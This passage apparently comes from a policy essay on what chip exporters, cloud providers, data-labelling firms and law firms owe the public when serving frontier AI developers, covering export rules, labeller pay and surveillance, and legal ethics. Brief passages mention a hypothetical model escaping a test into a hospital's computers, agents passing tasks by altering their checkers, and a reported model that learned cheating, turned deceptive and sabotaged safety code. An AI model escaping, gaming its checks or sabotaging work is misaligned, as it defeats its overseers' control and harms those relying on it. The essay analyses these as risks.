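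The third case shows how little a seller may learn from documents. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about the goods and their buyers. Physical inspections may also fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they had set up dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to inspect.

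### What Congress might add

The November rule controls the chips themselves. A chip that never leaves the United States is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents it over the internet appears to fall outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access wherever the chips are. 황 reports that the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have done so.

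Other bills would require chips to report their location. The best known is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced chips to include a way to verify each chip's location, and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it wasn't allowed to be. This bill does not appear to have become law either. Nvidia, which opposes compulsory controls inside chips, said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

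The method relies on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds, whatever its owner did to the software. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

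This would have made Hao Global's business much harder. It would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Johor that a company in Beijing uses is still where it is supposed to be.

### A careful Chinese customer and a careless American one

Suppose a data centre in Thailand has two prospective customers. A Shanghai insurer with an excellent safety record wants 250 B300 chips to run a model that reads claim forms. A Californian developer wants 20,000. The developer's last model escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers, and the developer has told the data centre that it plans to repeat the test with the same precautions.

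The insurer's order is over the limit, so the data centre needs a licence before it can supply the compute, but it doesn't need one for the developer's order. An American company could import the chips into Thailand without a licence, provided that the exporter filed its reports. If the developer used a data centre in Texas instead, the EAR would hardly apply.

Export rules are meant to keep military advantages from foreign rivals, so this is not a flaw by that standard. BIS's reasons for the November rule include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which AI safety researchers also fear. But the rule treats these as threats that a hostile government might pose on purpose. It does not cover a model that causes such harm because its developer has lost control of it, unless the developer is Chinese.

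The EAR contain a precedent for a different approach. Their controls on chemical and biological weapons apply in any country, including allies, so a seller has to consider what the customer will do as well as where it comes from. Congress could create a similar duty for dangerous AI development inside the United States, but this would take a new law because the EAR's authority is mainly over exports.

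### What would a safety red flag look like?

The knowledge standard could carry over only if a law said what the supplier had to know. An exporter can check whether a data centre serves a company based in China, but hardly any supplier could be aware of a high probability that a training run will cause a catastrophe, because that is a forecast. Even someone who accepts Hinton's 10 percent wouldn't usually call that a high probability, so hardly any supplier would breach a duty worded in this way. A narrower duty could work, such as a ban on supplying compute for a training run when the supplier knows that the developer has skipped a legally required test. The supplier would not have to settle the argument over AI risk to comply.

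Red flags would help it to find out. A useful one has to be visible in the supplier's ordinary work, rare among careful customers and open to an innocent explanation that the supplier can check. Here are some possibilities, next to the kind of export warning each resembles:

| Export red flag | Possible safety red flag | What the supplier could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer won't say what the goods are for | A developer won't say whether a large run falls under a state safety law | Which safety framework covers the run? |
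| The order doesn't fit the buyer's business | A developer wants one run billed as several small projects | Why split it? |
| The buyer refuses routine maintenance | A developer asks its cloud provider to switch off logs or security alerts | What records will replace them? |
| Earlier goods ended up with someone else | A model escaped from a test, and the next test uses the same set-up | What has changed, and who checked it? |

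The second of these flags is the strongest, because a careful developer has little reason to make such a request. The fourth is more serious but harder to judge, and a chip maker would rarely see the set-up. A labelling firm would need its own flags. A request for sample cyberattacks, for instance, could be meant to teach a model either to refuse to help with them or to carry them out.

Staff resignations and public warnings make poor red flags. They are easy to see, but they are most common at companies whose employees feel free to speak. If suppliers delayed orders because of open letters, developers would have a reason to stop their staff from signing them.

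Even good flags would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 percent of large customers are hiding a broken safety rule, and that a flag appears with 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 customers, 30 guilty ones and 95 innocent ones would be flagged, so about three quarters of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. These invented numbers illustrate why a red flag in export law calls for questions before a refusal. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a supplier could ask each of them detailed questions.

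Export law has two other tools that might be useful. One is the end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. A developer could certify that it had completed its required tests and would tell the provider about any escape. The certificate wouldn't stop a determined liar, as the Hao Global case suggests, but someone at the developer would have to sign the false statement. Asking for a certificate would also leave a supplier in a much better position than asking for nothing, as long as the supplier didn't ignore evidence that the certificate was false.

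BIS can also tell a single exporter by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination, without first writing a general rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing limits, to China. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion as a result. A safety agency with the same power could order every cloud provider that served a developer to pause a specific training run, so that no provider would have to decide alone whether the danger was real.

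### Should governments extend these duties to safety?

The best reason to impose a legal duty is that it can bind every supplier at once, so none could justify a sale by saying that a rival would make it anyway. Suppliers also wouldn't need to risk an antitrust suit by agreeing among themselves to refuse sales. Large suppliers already employ people to screen customers for export purposes, so adding a few questions for the biggest developers would cost them little. The Asian loan market shows how quickly such a duty can spread to companies it doesn't directly bind.

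One objection is that export rules rely on lists, and AI safety has no agreed list of what makes a developer dangerous. BIS would find it much harder to define "careless" than to define "China", and a supplier facing fines of twice the contract's value would probably turn away small or unfamiliar customers rather than study them. There are signs that this is already a problem in export law. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) introduces proposals for keeping compliance manageable while the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and talking to industry less. Limiting the duty to breaches of existing safety laws would answer much of this objection, but would leave out developers that were reckless without breaking any law.

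A more serious worry is the discretion export law gives officials. Courts interfere with it much less than with ordinary regulation because it concerns national security and foreign affairs. In May 2025 the government sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then withdrew them in July as part of a trade deal. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. If officials could bargain like this over a domestic developer's right to buy compute, they could reward their friends or punish a company that criticised them. Any such power would need published criteria, a time limit and a quick appeal to a judge. These safeguards would make it slower to use than a letter like the one Nvidia received.

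Suppliers that compete with their customers could also claim to find a red flag whenever they wanted to refuse service. The law would limit this abuse if it required suppliers to send unresolved flags to a regulator and barred them from refusing service over those flags until the regulator replied. But a supplier with a real and urgent concern would then have to keep the machines running while it waited, so the law would need an exception for emergencies such as an escape in progress.

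## What do data-labelling firms owe their workers and the public?

Labelling firms read a developer's instructions, so they could notice some safety red flags before any other supplier. Their product is also mostly human work, some of which harms the people who do it. They therefore have duties to their workers and to the public, which is affected by the abilities the data gives a model.

### From tagging pictures to writing exams

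Data-labelling firms began by selling labelled examples. A worker labels a photograph as a bicycle or a paragraph as hate speech, and a model learns to do the same from thousands of these labels. Firms later began to sell rankings too. Workers compare a chatbot's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), this produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs.

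Developers have since paid billions of dollars for similar checks in other professions. A lawyer or doctor writes a hard problem, an ideal answer and a detailed marking scheme, which software can apply to the model's attempts. Firms also build simulated tasks to train agents, which are models that do computer work on their own. A firm might copy an online shop, ask the agent to refund an order, and supply a program that checks whether the right customer got the right amount.

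Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI are the best-known data-labelling firms. Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers and works for Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. After Meta bought its large stake in Scale, though, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with the firm and that Google planned to leave. Some of that work may have continued, or the list may include former clients. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Surge has worked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

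PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train AI models in October 2026. That is about 300 times what the most junior labellers in Nairobi took home for work on ChatGPT.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen people read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to stop such text from reaching users. This account comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

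OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000. Sama disputes much of what the workers said about their conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time, alone or in groups |

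All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four interviews can't show how common such harm was among three dozen people. But nobody disputes what the passages contained, and a monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material suggests Sama knew the work was hard to bear.

In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a pilot project, and a billing document categorised some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI over the images, eight months early, but managers told staff it was because *Time* had just exposed conditions among Sama's Facebook moderators. Both reasons may have played a part.

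The workers were only partly relieved. Most moved to projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

### Is the pay good?

There is evidence that data-labelling jobs can benefit workers. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, randomly divided 1,115 young applicants into three groups. One got training and a referral to a job at Sama, another got only the training, and a comparison group got neither. After two and a half years, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the group with referrals earned 37 percent more than the comparison group's average of 13,440 shillings a month, had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower and was more satisfied with life. Training alone brought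 no gain, so the benefit came from the jobs.

J-PAL puts average pay at Sama at 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Perrigo found that junior labellers on the OpenAI project took home less than $1.52 an hour, the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Kenya has several minimum wages and Sama's average included better-paid staff. The trial also ran from 2017 to 2020, when the recruits were tagging images. It is good evidence that ordinary labelling paid better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether an extra $70 a month made up for reading about child abuse all day.

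The trial also did not cover what happens when the work stops. In April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Vota, who once supported the model, points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026) that nobody has measured how so many people with the same skills fare when they look for work in the same month.

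### Employer and buyer

OpenAI told *Time* that Sama was responsible for pay and for the workers' mental health. That seems right for daily management. Sama set the shifts and targets, hired the counsellors and knew which workers were struggling, so it owed its workers a tolerable workload, proper treatment and a way to refuse the worst material without losing their jobs.

But OpenAI chose the passages and agreed the price. It also said it had understood that Sama would limit exposure and let workers opt out, so it knew these protections mattered. A buyer in that position should write them into the contract and check that they exist, for instance by paying someone independent to interview workers. OpenAI was in the same position as Nike was with its contractors. If Sama wronged its staff, Sama was the principal wrongdoer and OpenAI contributed to the wrong.

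Kenyan courts are considering how far a buyer's legal duty goes, in cases about Facebook moderators who worked for Sama. Meta never formally employed them, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the litigation as a test of whether Meta can therefore avoid responsibility for their welfare. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, but did not decide whether Meta had done wrong. In a separate claim, thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

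The buyer's share matters more now that Sama is closing. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November on a letter telling creditors that the company was selling its assets. Workers who win damages may find little left to collect. If only the employer owes them anything, a developer can avoid liability by sending its most harmful work to a contractor that is bankrupt by the time workers sue. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, is asking for compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

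### American lawsuits and European complaints

In the United States, the main dispute is whether labellers are employees. Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that it took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when tasks overran its time estimates. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale would have struggled to prove the second condition because it sells labelling.

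Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval. The deal covers Californians who worked for Scale between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The firm takes the deal as a sign that the claim was strong. It may be right, but a settlement doesn't bind judges in later cases.

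*Schuster v. Scale AI* concerns psychological harm from repeated exposure to violent and toxic content, according to the National Law Review. Sama's workers made much the same complaint, but the workers in this case are freelancers, who have no employer to provide counselling. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day another former worker sued over wages, according to Gazetteer SF.

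In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's freelancers while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers were able to replay a whole session as a video. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and that no regulator has found wrongdoing. Scale's appeal to consent looks weak, because European regulators doubt that people consent freely when they would lose work by refusing.

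Some monitoring is useful, because a freelancer who secretly has a chatbot write the answers sells the developer worthless data. But a firm could check for that with a few spot tests, and it would then hold far less monitoring data that could be stolen.

### What should a firm ask before it teaches biology or hacking?

Much of the firms' work makes models safer. Someone had to read the passages that trained ChatGPT's detector, and people have to write the examples that teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But the same experts can also produce material that makes a model more dangerous.

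Suppose a developer orders 400 virology problems with answers and marking schemes. It may want to test how much its model knows, teach the model to refuse, or make the model better at virology so that it can help develop vaccines. The marking scheme is a good clue to the developer's purpose. If a model earns full marks by declining to answer, the developer is teaching refusal. If a model earns full marks by giving a correct laboratory procedure, the data can be used for testing or training, and the labelling firm has to ask the developer which it intends.

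Scale AI has experience of handling such material. In 2024 it worked with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, on 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The writers removed the most sensitive information before publishing them, and used the questions to check how well a new technique could erase such knowledge from a model. A careful firm could get answers to questions like these before it accepts a similar order:

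- Which person at the developer, outside the project team, approved the request?
- Is the data for testing, for teaching refusal or for building a skill, and does the contract forbid other uses?
- Would the answers help an attacker more than a textbook does? Someone trained in biosecurity should judge this, and can cut steps the customer doesn't need.
- Who will be able to use the finished model, and what will stop them from misusing the skill?

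Sama's image project shows why approval matters. Sama said its staff had accepted the request without proper vetting. It dismissed them and tightened its checks on sales.

Hacking work is harder to judge than biology work, because finding a weakness in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A firm could reasonably supply practice networks for an agent to break into if the developer keeps them isolated from the internet and limits who can use the trained agent.

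A firm also has to make sure its tasks reward the intended behaviour. If an agent can pass a task by altering the program that checks its work, training will teach it to do so. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other ways and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. A task that teaches cheating is a fault in the labelling firm's own product, even if no customer ordered anything dangerous.

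### Can it rely on the developer's safety tests?

A labelling firm has to rely on the developer up to a point, because the developer has the model and the firm doesn't. The law on dangerous materials treats a similar kind of reliance. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a broker had sold asbestos to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about it. California's Supreme Court held that a supplier may leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn users, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to do so. The court let a verdict against the broker stand.

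By analogy, a labelling firm that never asked about a developer's tests can't later claim to have relied on them. It should know which tests cover the ability it is helping to build, and whether anyone outside the developer sees the results. Continuing to rely on the tests would also be unreasonable after one of the developer's models had escaped during testing.

The tests also come late, because by the time a developer discovers that its model can design a pathogen, it has already used the data. The firm could instead deliver the data in batches, handing over 100 of the 400 virology problems and sending the rest only after the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities and shared the result. Developers in a hurry would dislike this, but it wouldn't be necessary for most of what a labelling firm sells.

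### When the customer is only "the client"

ifeng tells the story of Katya, who lost her job in content marketing to AI and then found work through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and marking schemes. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never told the workers what the project was for. Two days after she started, Mercor paused it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

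Katya needed the money and couldn't have found out whose model she was training, so she would have had an excellent excuse if the data had turned out to be harmful. Workers have a further excuse when each does only a small part of the work. If forty biologists each write ten of the 400 virology problems, none of them can see that together the problems cover every step from obtaining a virus to spreading it.

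The firm can see it, because it collects all 400. It usually also knows who is paying. It is less likely to know the purpose, but it could ask. Developers have a fair reason for secrecy, since rivals could learn a lot from their training data. That was why Meta's investment worried Scale's other customers. This justifies hiding the client's name from forty freelancers, but not hiding the purpose from one or two reviewers at the firm who have signed a confidentiality agreement and read the whole order.

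Some data-labelling firms get work through an intermediary that won't name the customer. This hardly matters when the job is labelling pictures of bicycles, but a firm that accepts the same terms for virology data has chosen not to know whom it is working for. By Lepora and Goodin's test, it could and should have found out. Even if it couldn't learn the name, it could have turned down the job. Workers who suspect something is wrong also need a way to reach the people who review such jobs without losing their next assignment.

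### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was among the victims. The breach exposed sensitive information about its contractors, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Claw Times reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ posted samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

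After the breach, Mercor's customers worried about their own secrets. Meta suspended its work with the firm, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI said the breach had not affected its users' data but that it was checking whether its training data had leaked. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log paid hours, and nobody told them directly why. They may have lost private data and income in the same week, through no fault of their own.

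At least seven class actions followed within weeks. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Whatever the courts decide, a firm would have less data to lose if it took fewer screenshots and deleted them sooner.

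No public evidence shows that the hackers took anything dangerous to outsiders. But if a labelling firm holds the answers to 400 virology problems, a thief could use them directly or sell them to a developer that does no safety testing. The firm should keep such material on machines separate from its ordinary software and delete its copy once the customer confirms delivery.

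## What may consultancies and law firms do for an AI developer?

Law firms also hold a developer's secrets, under stricter rules than the contracts that bind labelling firms. A lawyer who reveals a client's confidences can lose the right to practise. The same professional rules limit what a lawyer may help a client do, and consultancies have no comparable code.

Law firms do four main kinds of work for frontier developers. They defend developers in court, as in the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. They advise on what the law requires, for instance whether SB 53 obliges a developer to report a model's misbehaviour as an incident. They structure deals, such as cloud contracts and Anthropic's share sale. Some also lobby legislators about future laws.

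These kinds of work affect the public differently. Advice on compliance probably makes people safer, because a developer that misunderstands a reporting duty will often break it. Lawyers who arrange a share sale help fund the next training run, so their position is much like a cloud provider's. Lobbying can change the rules for every developer. Defending a developer in court mostly affects who pays for harm already done, although a developer that always wins has less reason to be careful.

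### The professional rules

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind nobody until a state adopts them, and most states have adopted them with changes. Four of the rules matter most here:

- Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may still explain the legal consequences of any plan.
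- Rule 1.13 makes the organisation the client, rather than its executives. A lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the organisation substantially must normally tell someone more senior, and if necessary the board.
- Rule 1.6(b)(1) allows a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", as For The Defense (2019), a magazine for defence lawyers, quotes it.
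- Rule 1.16 sets out when a lawyer must or may stop acting for a client. Since August 2023 it has also required lawyers to inquire into the facts of each matter, both before they accept it and while they work on it.

According to Holland & Knight (2020), a 2020 ABA opinion endorsed earlier rulings that wilful blindness in suspicious circumstances may amount to the actual knowledge required for a violation of Rule 1.2(d). But a lawyer who has made reasonable inquiries may believe an otherwise trustworthy client.

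The duty to inquire resembles the know-your-customer rules for banks and, like them, arose from concern about money laundering. The American Bar Association's *Revised Resolution 100* (2023) explains that lawyers had unwittingly helped clients to launder money, and that an international review in 2016 had criticised the US profession for checking its clients too little. The amount of checking depends on the risk. A lawyer should consider who the client is, who owns it, what work it wants, which countries are involved and where the money comes from. Bloomberg Law's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Assess Would-Be Clients for Crime Risk* (2024) reported a later ABA opinion that lawyers must look further if their first questions leave doubts about crime or fraud, though they need not remove every concern.

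OpenAI or Anthropic would pass such a check easily. The list doesn't cover what a client's product might do to other people, and a lawyer looks for crime or fraud rather than danger. States have also been slow to adopt the duty. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* has included it since August 2025, but Wernz (2025) reports in *Quandaries & Quagmires* that Minnesota had not adopted it by July 2025. The D.C. Bar (2026) was still asking for comments on a version of it in March 2026.

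California's rules matter most for this subject, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* differs from the Model Rules in several ways:

| Situation | ABA Model Rules | California |
|---|---|---|
| The client's plan is illegal but neither criminal nor fraudulent | Rule 1.2(d) doesn't bar help | The lawyer may not help |
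| An employee's violation is likely to injure the company badly | The lawyer must normally report it up to the board if necessary | The same |
| The board insists on a clear violation | The lawyer may tell outsiders in order to protect the company | The lawyer may not tell outsiders |
| Someone may be killed or badly hurt | The lawyer may disclose if the harm is reasonably certain | The lawyer may disclose only to prevent a criminal act likely to cause the harm |
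| The lawyer finds a lawful plan repugnant | The lawyer may resign | This is not a ground for resigning |
| A new client arrives | The lawyer must inquire into the facts | The rules contain no express duty to inquire |

California is thus stricter than the ABA about what a lawyer may help with, and stricter about keeping quiet afterwards.

### A false safety filing

Suppose an outside lawyer gives SB 53 advice to the Californian developer that hid its incident from the state in March. She had no part in the safety report of 20 March, which claimed the monitoring had never failed. A week later, while preparing the company's next submission, she reads an engineer's email and realises the report was false.

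She can't repeat the claim in the new submission. The ABA's Rule 1.2(d) covers only criminal or fraudulent conduct, and SB 53 carries only civil penalties, so she would have to ask whether the statement was fraudulent. It probably was, since the executives meant to deceive. Otherwise, Rule 1.16 would still require her to withdraw if her work would result in a violation of law. California's rule covers a violation of any law, so she can skip the question there. New York Legal Ethics points out that New York's rule is also broader than the ABA's because it refers to "illegal" instead of "criminal" conduct.

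She must also report the matter up if it is likely to injure the company substantially. A $1 million fine wouldn't do that to a large developer, but this developer might soon face lawsuits from investors and a regulator that no longer trusts its filings. She should probably conclude that the duty applies. She would start with the company's general counsel and go to the board if that failed. *Duties to Organizational Clients* (Simon, 2016) warns against a "Managerialist Fallacy", which is treating senior managers as if they were the client. That mistake would be easy to make here because the managers who pay her bills are the people who hid the incident.

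If the board also refuses to correct the report, she can do little except resign without telling the state what she knows. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) would let her tell outsiders about a clear violation, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. Danger to the public is not a ground for disclosure under that rule. California doesn't allow even that, and neither does Washington, according to the D.C. Bar. The exception for saving lives is unlikely to help her, because a false report isn't itself a crime likely to kill anyone.

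She would have another option if the developer repeated the false claim in a share prospectus. A rule of the US securities regulator lets lawyers who work on such filings report to the regulator without the client's consent, in order to prevent a violation likely to cause investors or the company substantial financial injury. Some state bars have doubted that the rule overrides their own confidentiality rules. If it does, investors are more likely to learn the truth from a developer's lawyer than are the people the safety report was meant to protect.

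If the state investigates and the developer hires a firm to defend it, the firm's lawyers may make the state prove its case, but they may not offer the false report to a court as true. The permission in Rule 1.13 to tell outsiders doesn't extend to lawyers who learned the facts while defending the company or investigating the alleged violation. This exception is justified, because executives would tell their defence lawyers nothing if they expected those lawyers to report them.

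### A lawful release that looks reckless

Now suppose the developer has obeyed every law. Shortly before it releases a model, its lawyer reads a memo in which the safety staff estimate a 5 percent chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 2,000 people. The executives have read the memo and plan to release the model anyway.

A lawyer who thinks the release is reckless can say so. The Model Rules and California's commentary both allow lawyers to raise moral considerations as well as legal ones. She can also take the matter to the board. But according to California's commentary, it is not a lawyer's place to decide a company's policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk".

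In California she may not warn the public either, because a lawful release is not a criminal act. The Model Rules no longer require a crime or imminent harm before a lawyer may reveal a client's information. In 2001 the law professor Michael Dorf welcomed the change in FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers' competing obligations*, giving the example of an imaginary company that spills plutonium. The plutonium will poison people through the groundwater, but perhaps not for years, so under the old rule the company's lawyer had to keep quiet.

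The phrase "reasonably certain" is still a problem for her. The official commentary gives the example of a client that has discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. A lawyer may disclose this if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will contract a life-threatening disease. Suppose 100,000 people drink it and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling ill. On average 100 people will fall ill, and it is practically certain that at least one will. The expected number of deaths from the model is also 100, but that average comes from a 5 percent chance of 2,000 deaths and a 95 percent chance of none.

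She could argue that the commentary refers to a substantial risk and that 5 percent is substantial, but few lawyers would risk their licence on that argument. The choice would be harder in North Dakota or Illinois, which require disclosure where the ABA only permits it (the Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* draws this contrast). A lawyer there who misjudged whether 5 percent is substantial could break the rules either by disclosing or by staying silent.

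A lawyer could also resign. The Model Rules allow this if she finds the client's plan repugnant. California's rules don't, though most clients would presumably agree to let go of a lawyer who had lost faith in them. In either case, she must protect the client's interests as she leaves, such as by giving it time to hire someone else. Unlike a cloud provider, which can delay a model's release by withdrawing, she is required by the rules to try to avoid causing a delay.

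### Does a lawyer answer for a client's lawful plans?

California's commentary also provides that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's "political, economic, social or moral views or activities". The state bar therefore won't assume that a lawyer endorses what her client does, but she might still share the blame for a reckless release by Lepora and Goodin's standard, which requires only a knowing contribution to a wrong.

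Stephen Pepper, a law professor at the University of Denver, gave the best-known defence of the neutral lawyer in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986). He started from the value of autonomy. The law leaves people free to do many things that others think wrong, and in a complicated society they often need a lawyer to use that freedom. If lawyers helped only with plans they approved of, their consciences would replace their clients', and people would in effect live under an oligarchy of lawyers. Pepper therefore thought that a lawyer acts well by helping with any lawful plan. But he wanted lawyers to discuss the morality of a plan with the client, and he left room for conscientious objection in extreme cases.

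A developer's lawyer could make the same case. If every large firm refused to help with releases it considered reckless, unelected law partners would be setting AI policy.

David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, replied to Pepper in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), named after the Greek play in which women refuse sex to their husbands until they end a war. He argued that Pepper confused the value of choosing freely with the value of what is chosen. It is good that people can decide for themselves whether to lie to a friend, but lying is still wrong, and helping someone lie may be wrong too. Luban also thought that societies depend on people refusing to cooperate with conduct that is legal but wrong. He saw no reason why a lawyer should have less freedom to refuse than a printer, who can turn down a pamphlet. He did not think such refusals would make lawyers an oligarchy, because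 lawyers disagree with one another and most clients would soon find one who was willing.

This is a good reply to Pepper, but it creates a problem for Luban. If a client can easily find another lawyer, refusing does little to protect the public, though it may still keep the lawyer from being complicit.

Luban made an exception for criminal defence, where the state's power threatens an individual who may have nobody else on his side. That exception would cover an engineer charged with hacking. It seems a poor fit for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars resisting a bereaved parent's claim, although even that developer is entitled to make the parent prove the facts.

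Bradley Wendel, in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), defended lawyers on other grounds. He argued that people who disagree deeply about what is just live together by settling disputes through laws they can all treat as binding for the time being. A lawyer disrespects that settlement if she overrides the law with her own morality or hunts for ways around it. On this view, she may help a client claim only what the law actually gives it, which can be less than the client could get away with. She could tell a developer that its training run falls below a legal threshold, but she couldn't help it present one large run as two small ones.

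Wendel's account seems the most useful of the three for AI work, but it depends on there being a settlement to respect. California has a settlement of sorts in SB 53, but people in other countries had no part in making it and would share the risk. A law firm also cannot easily appeal to the settlement if it lobbied to shape it. If a firm helps defeat a safety rule and then tells critics that its client breaks no rules, it is relying partly on its own work.

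Pepper's argument doesn't support lobbying either, because it concerns people's access to the law as it stands, and lobbyists try to change the law. So a firm has the best moral defence for court work and compliance advice, a weaker one for deals and the weakest for lobbying. Companies have a right to petition the government, but that right doesn't oblige any particular law firm to lobby for them.

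### The campaign over fossil-fuel clients

Law students have already protested over a similar question. In January 2020, students at Harvard disrupted a recruiting reception held by the law firm Paul, Weiss because it defended the oil company ExxonMobil. A month earlier, a New York judge had ruled that the state failed to prove Exxon misled investors about the costs of climate change. The students were therefore objecting to the kind of legal work that is easiest to justify, defending a client in court, just after the client had won.

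Law Students for Climate Accountability, which grew out of this campaign, broadened the complaint. Later in 2020 it published its first scorecard, which graded the 100 most prestigious US firms on five years of litigation, deals and lobbying. The group found that the firms had worked on ten times as many cases that made climate change worse as cases that addressed it, and had lobbied five times as much for fossil-fuel companies as for renewable-energy companies. It asked firms to take no new fossil-fuel work and to phase out existing work by 2025. No large firm is known to have done so, and Paul, Weiss kept Exxon as a client.

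In March 2023 more than 120 lawyers in England signed a declaration that they would not act for new fossil-fuel projects or against peaceful climate protesters. The barristers among them took a greater risk than American lawyers would have, because the "cab-rank rule" normally requires English barristers to accept any case within their field, whereas an American lawyer may turn away almost any client unless a court makes the appointment. The next month the Law Society, which represents English solicitors, issued guidance confirming that solicitors could decline work on climate grounds.

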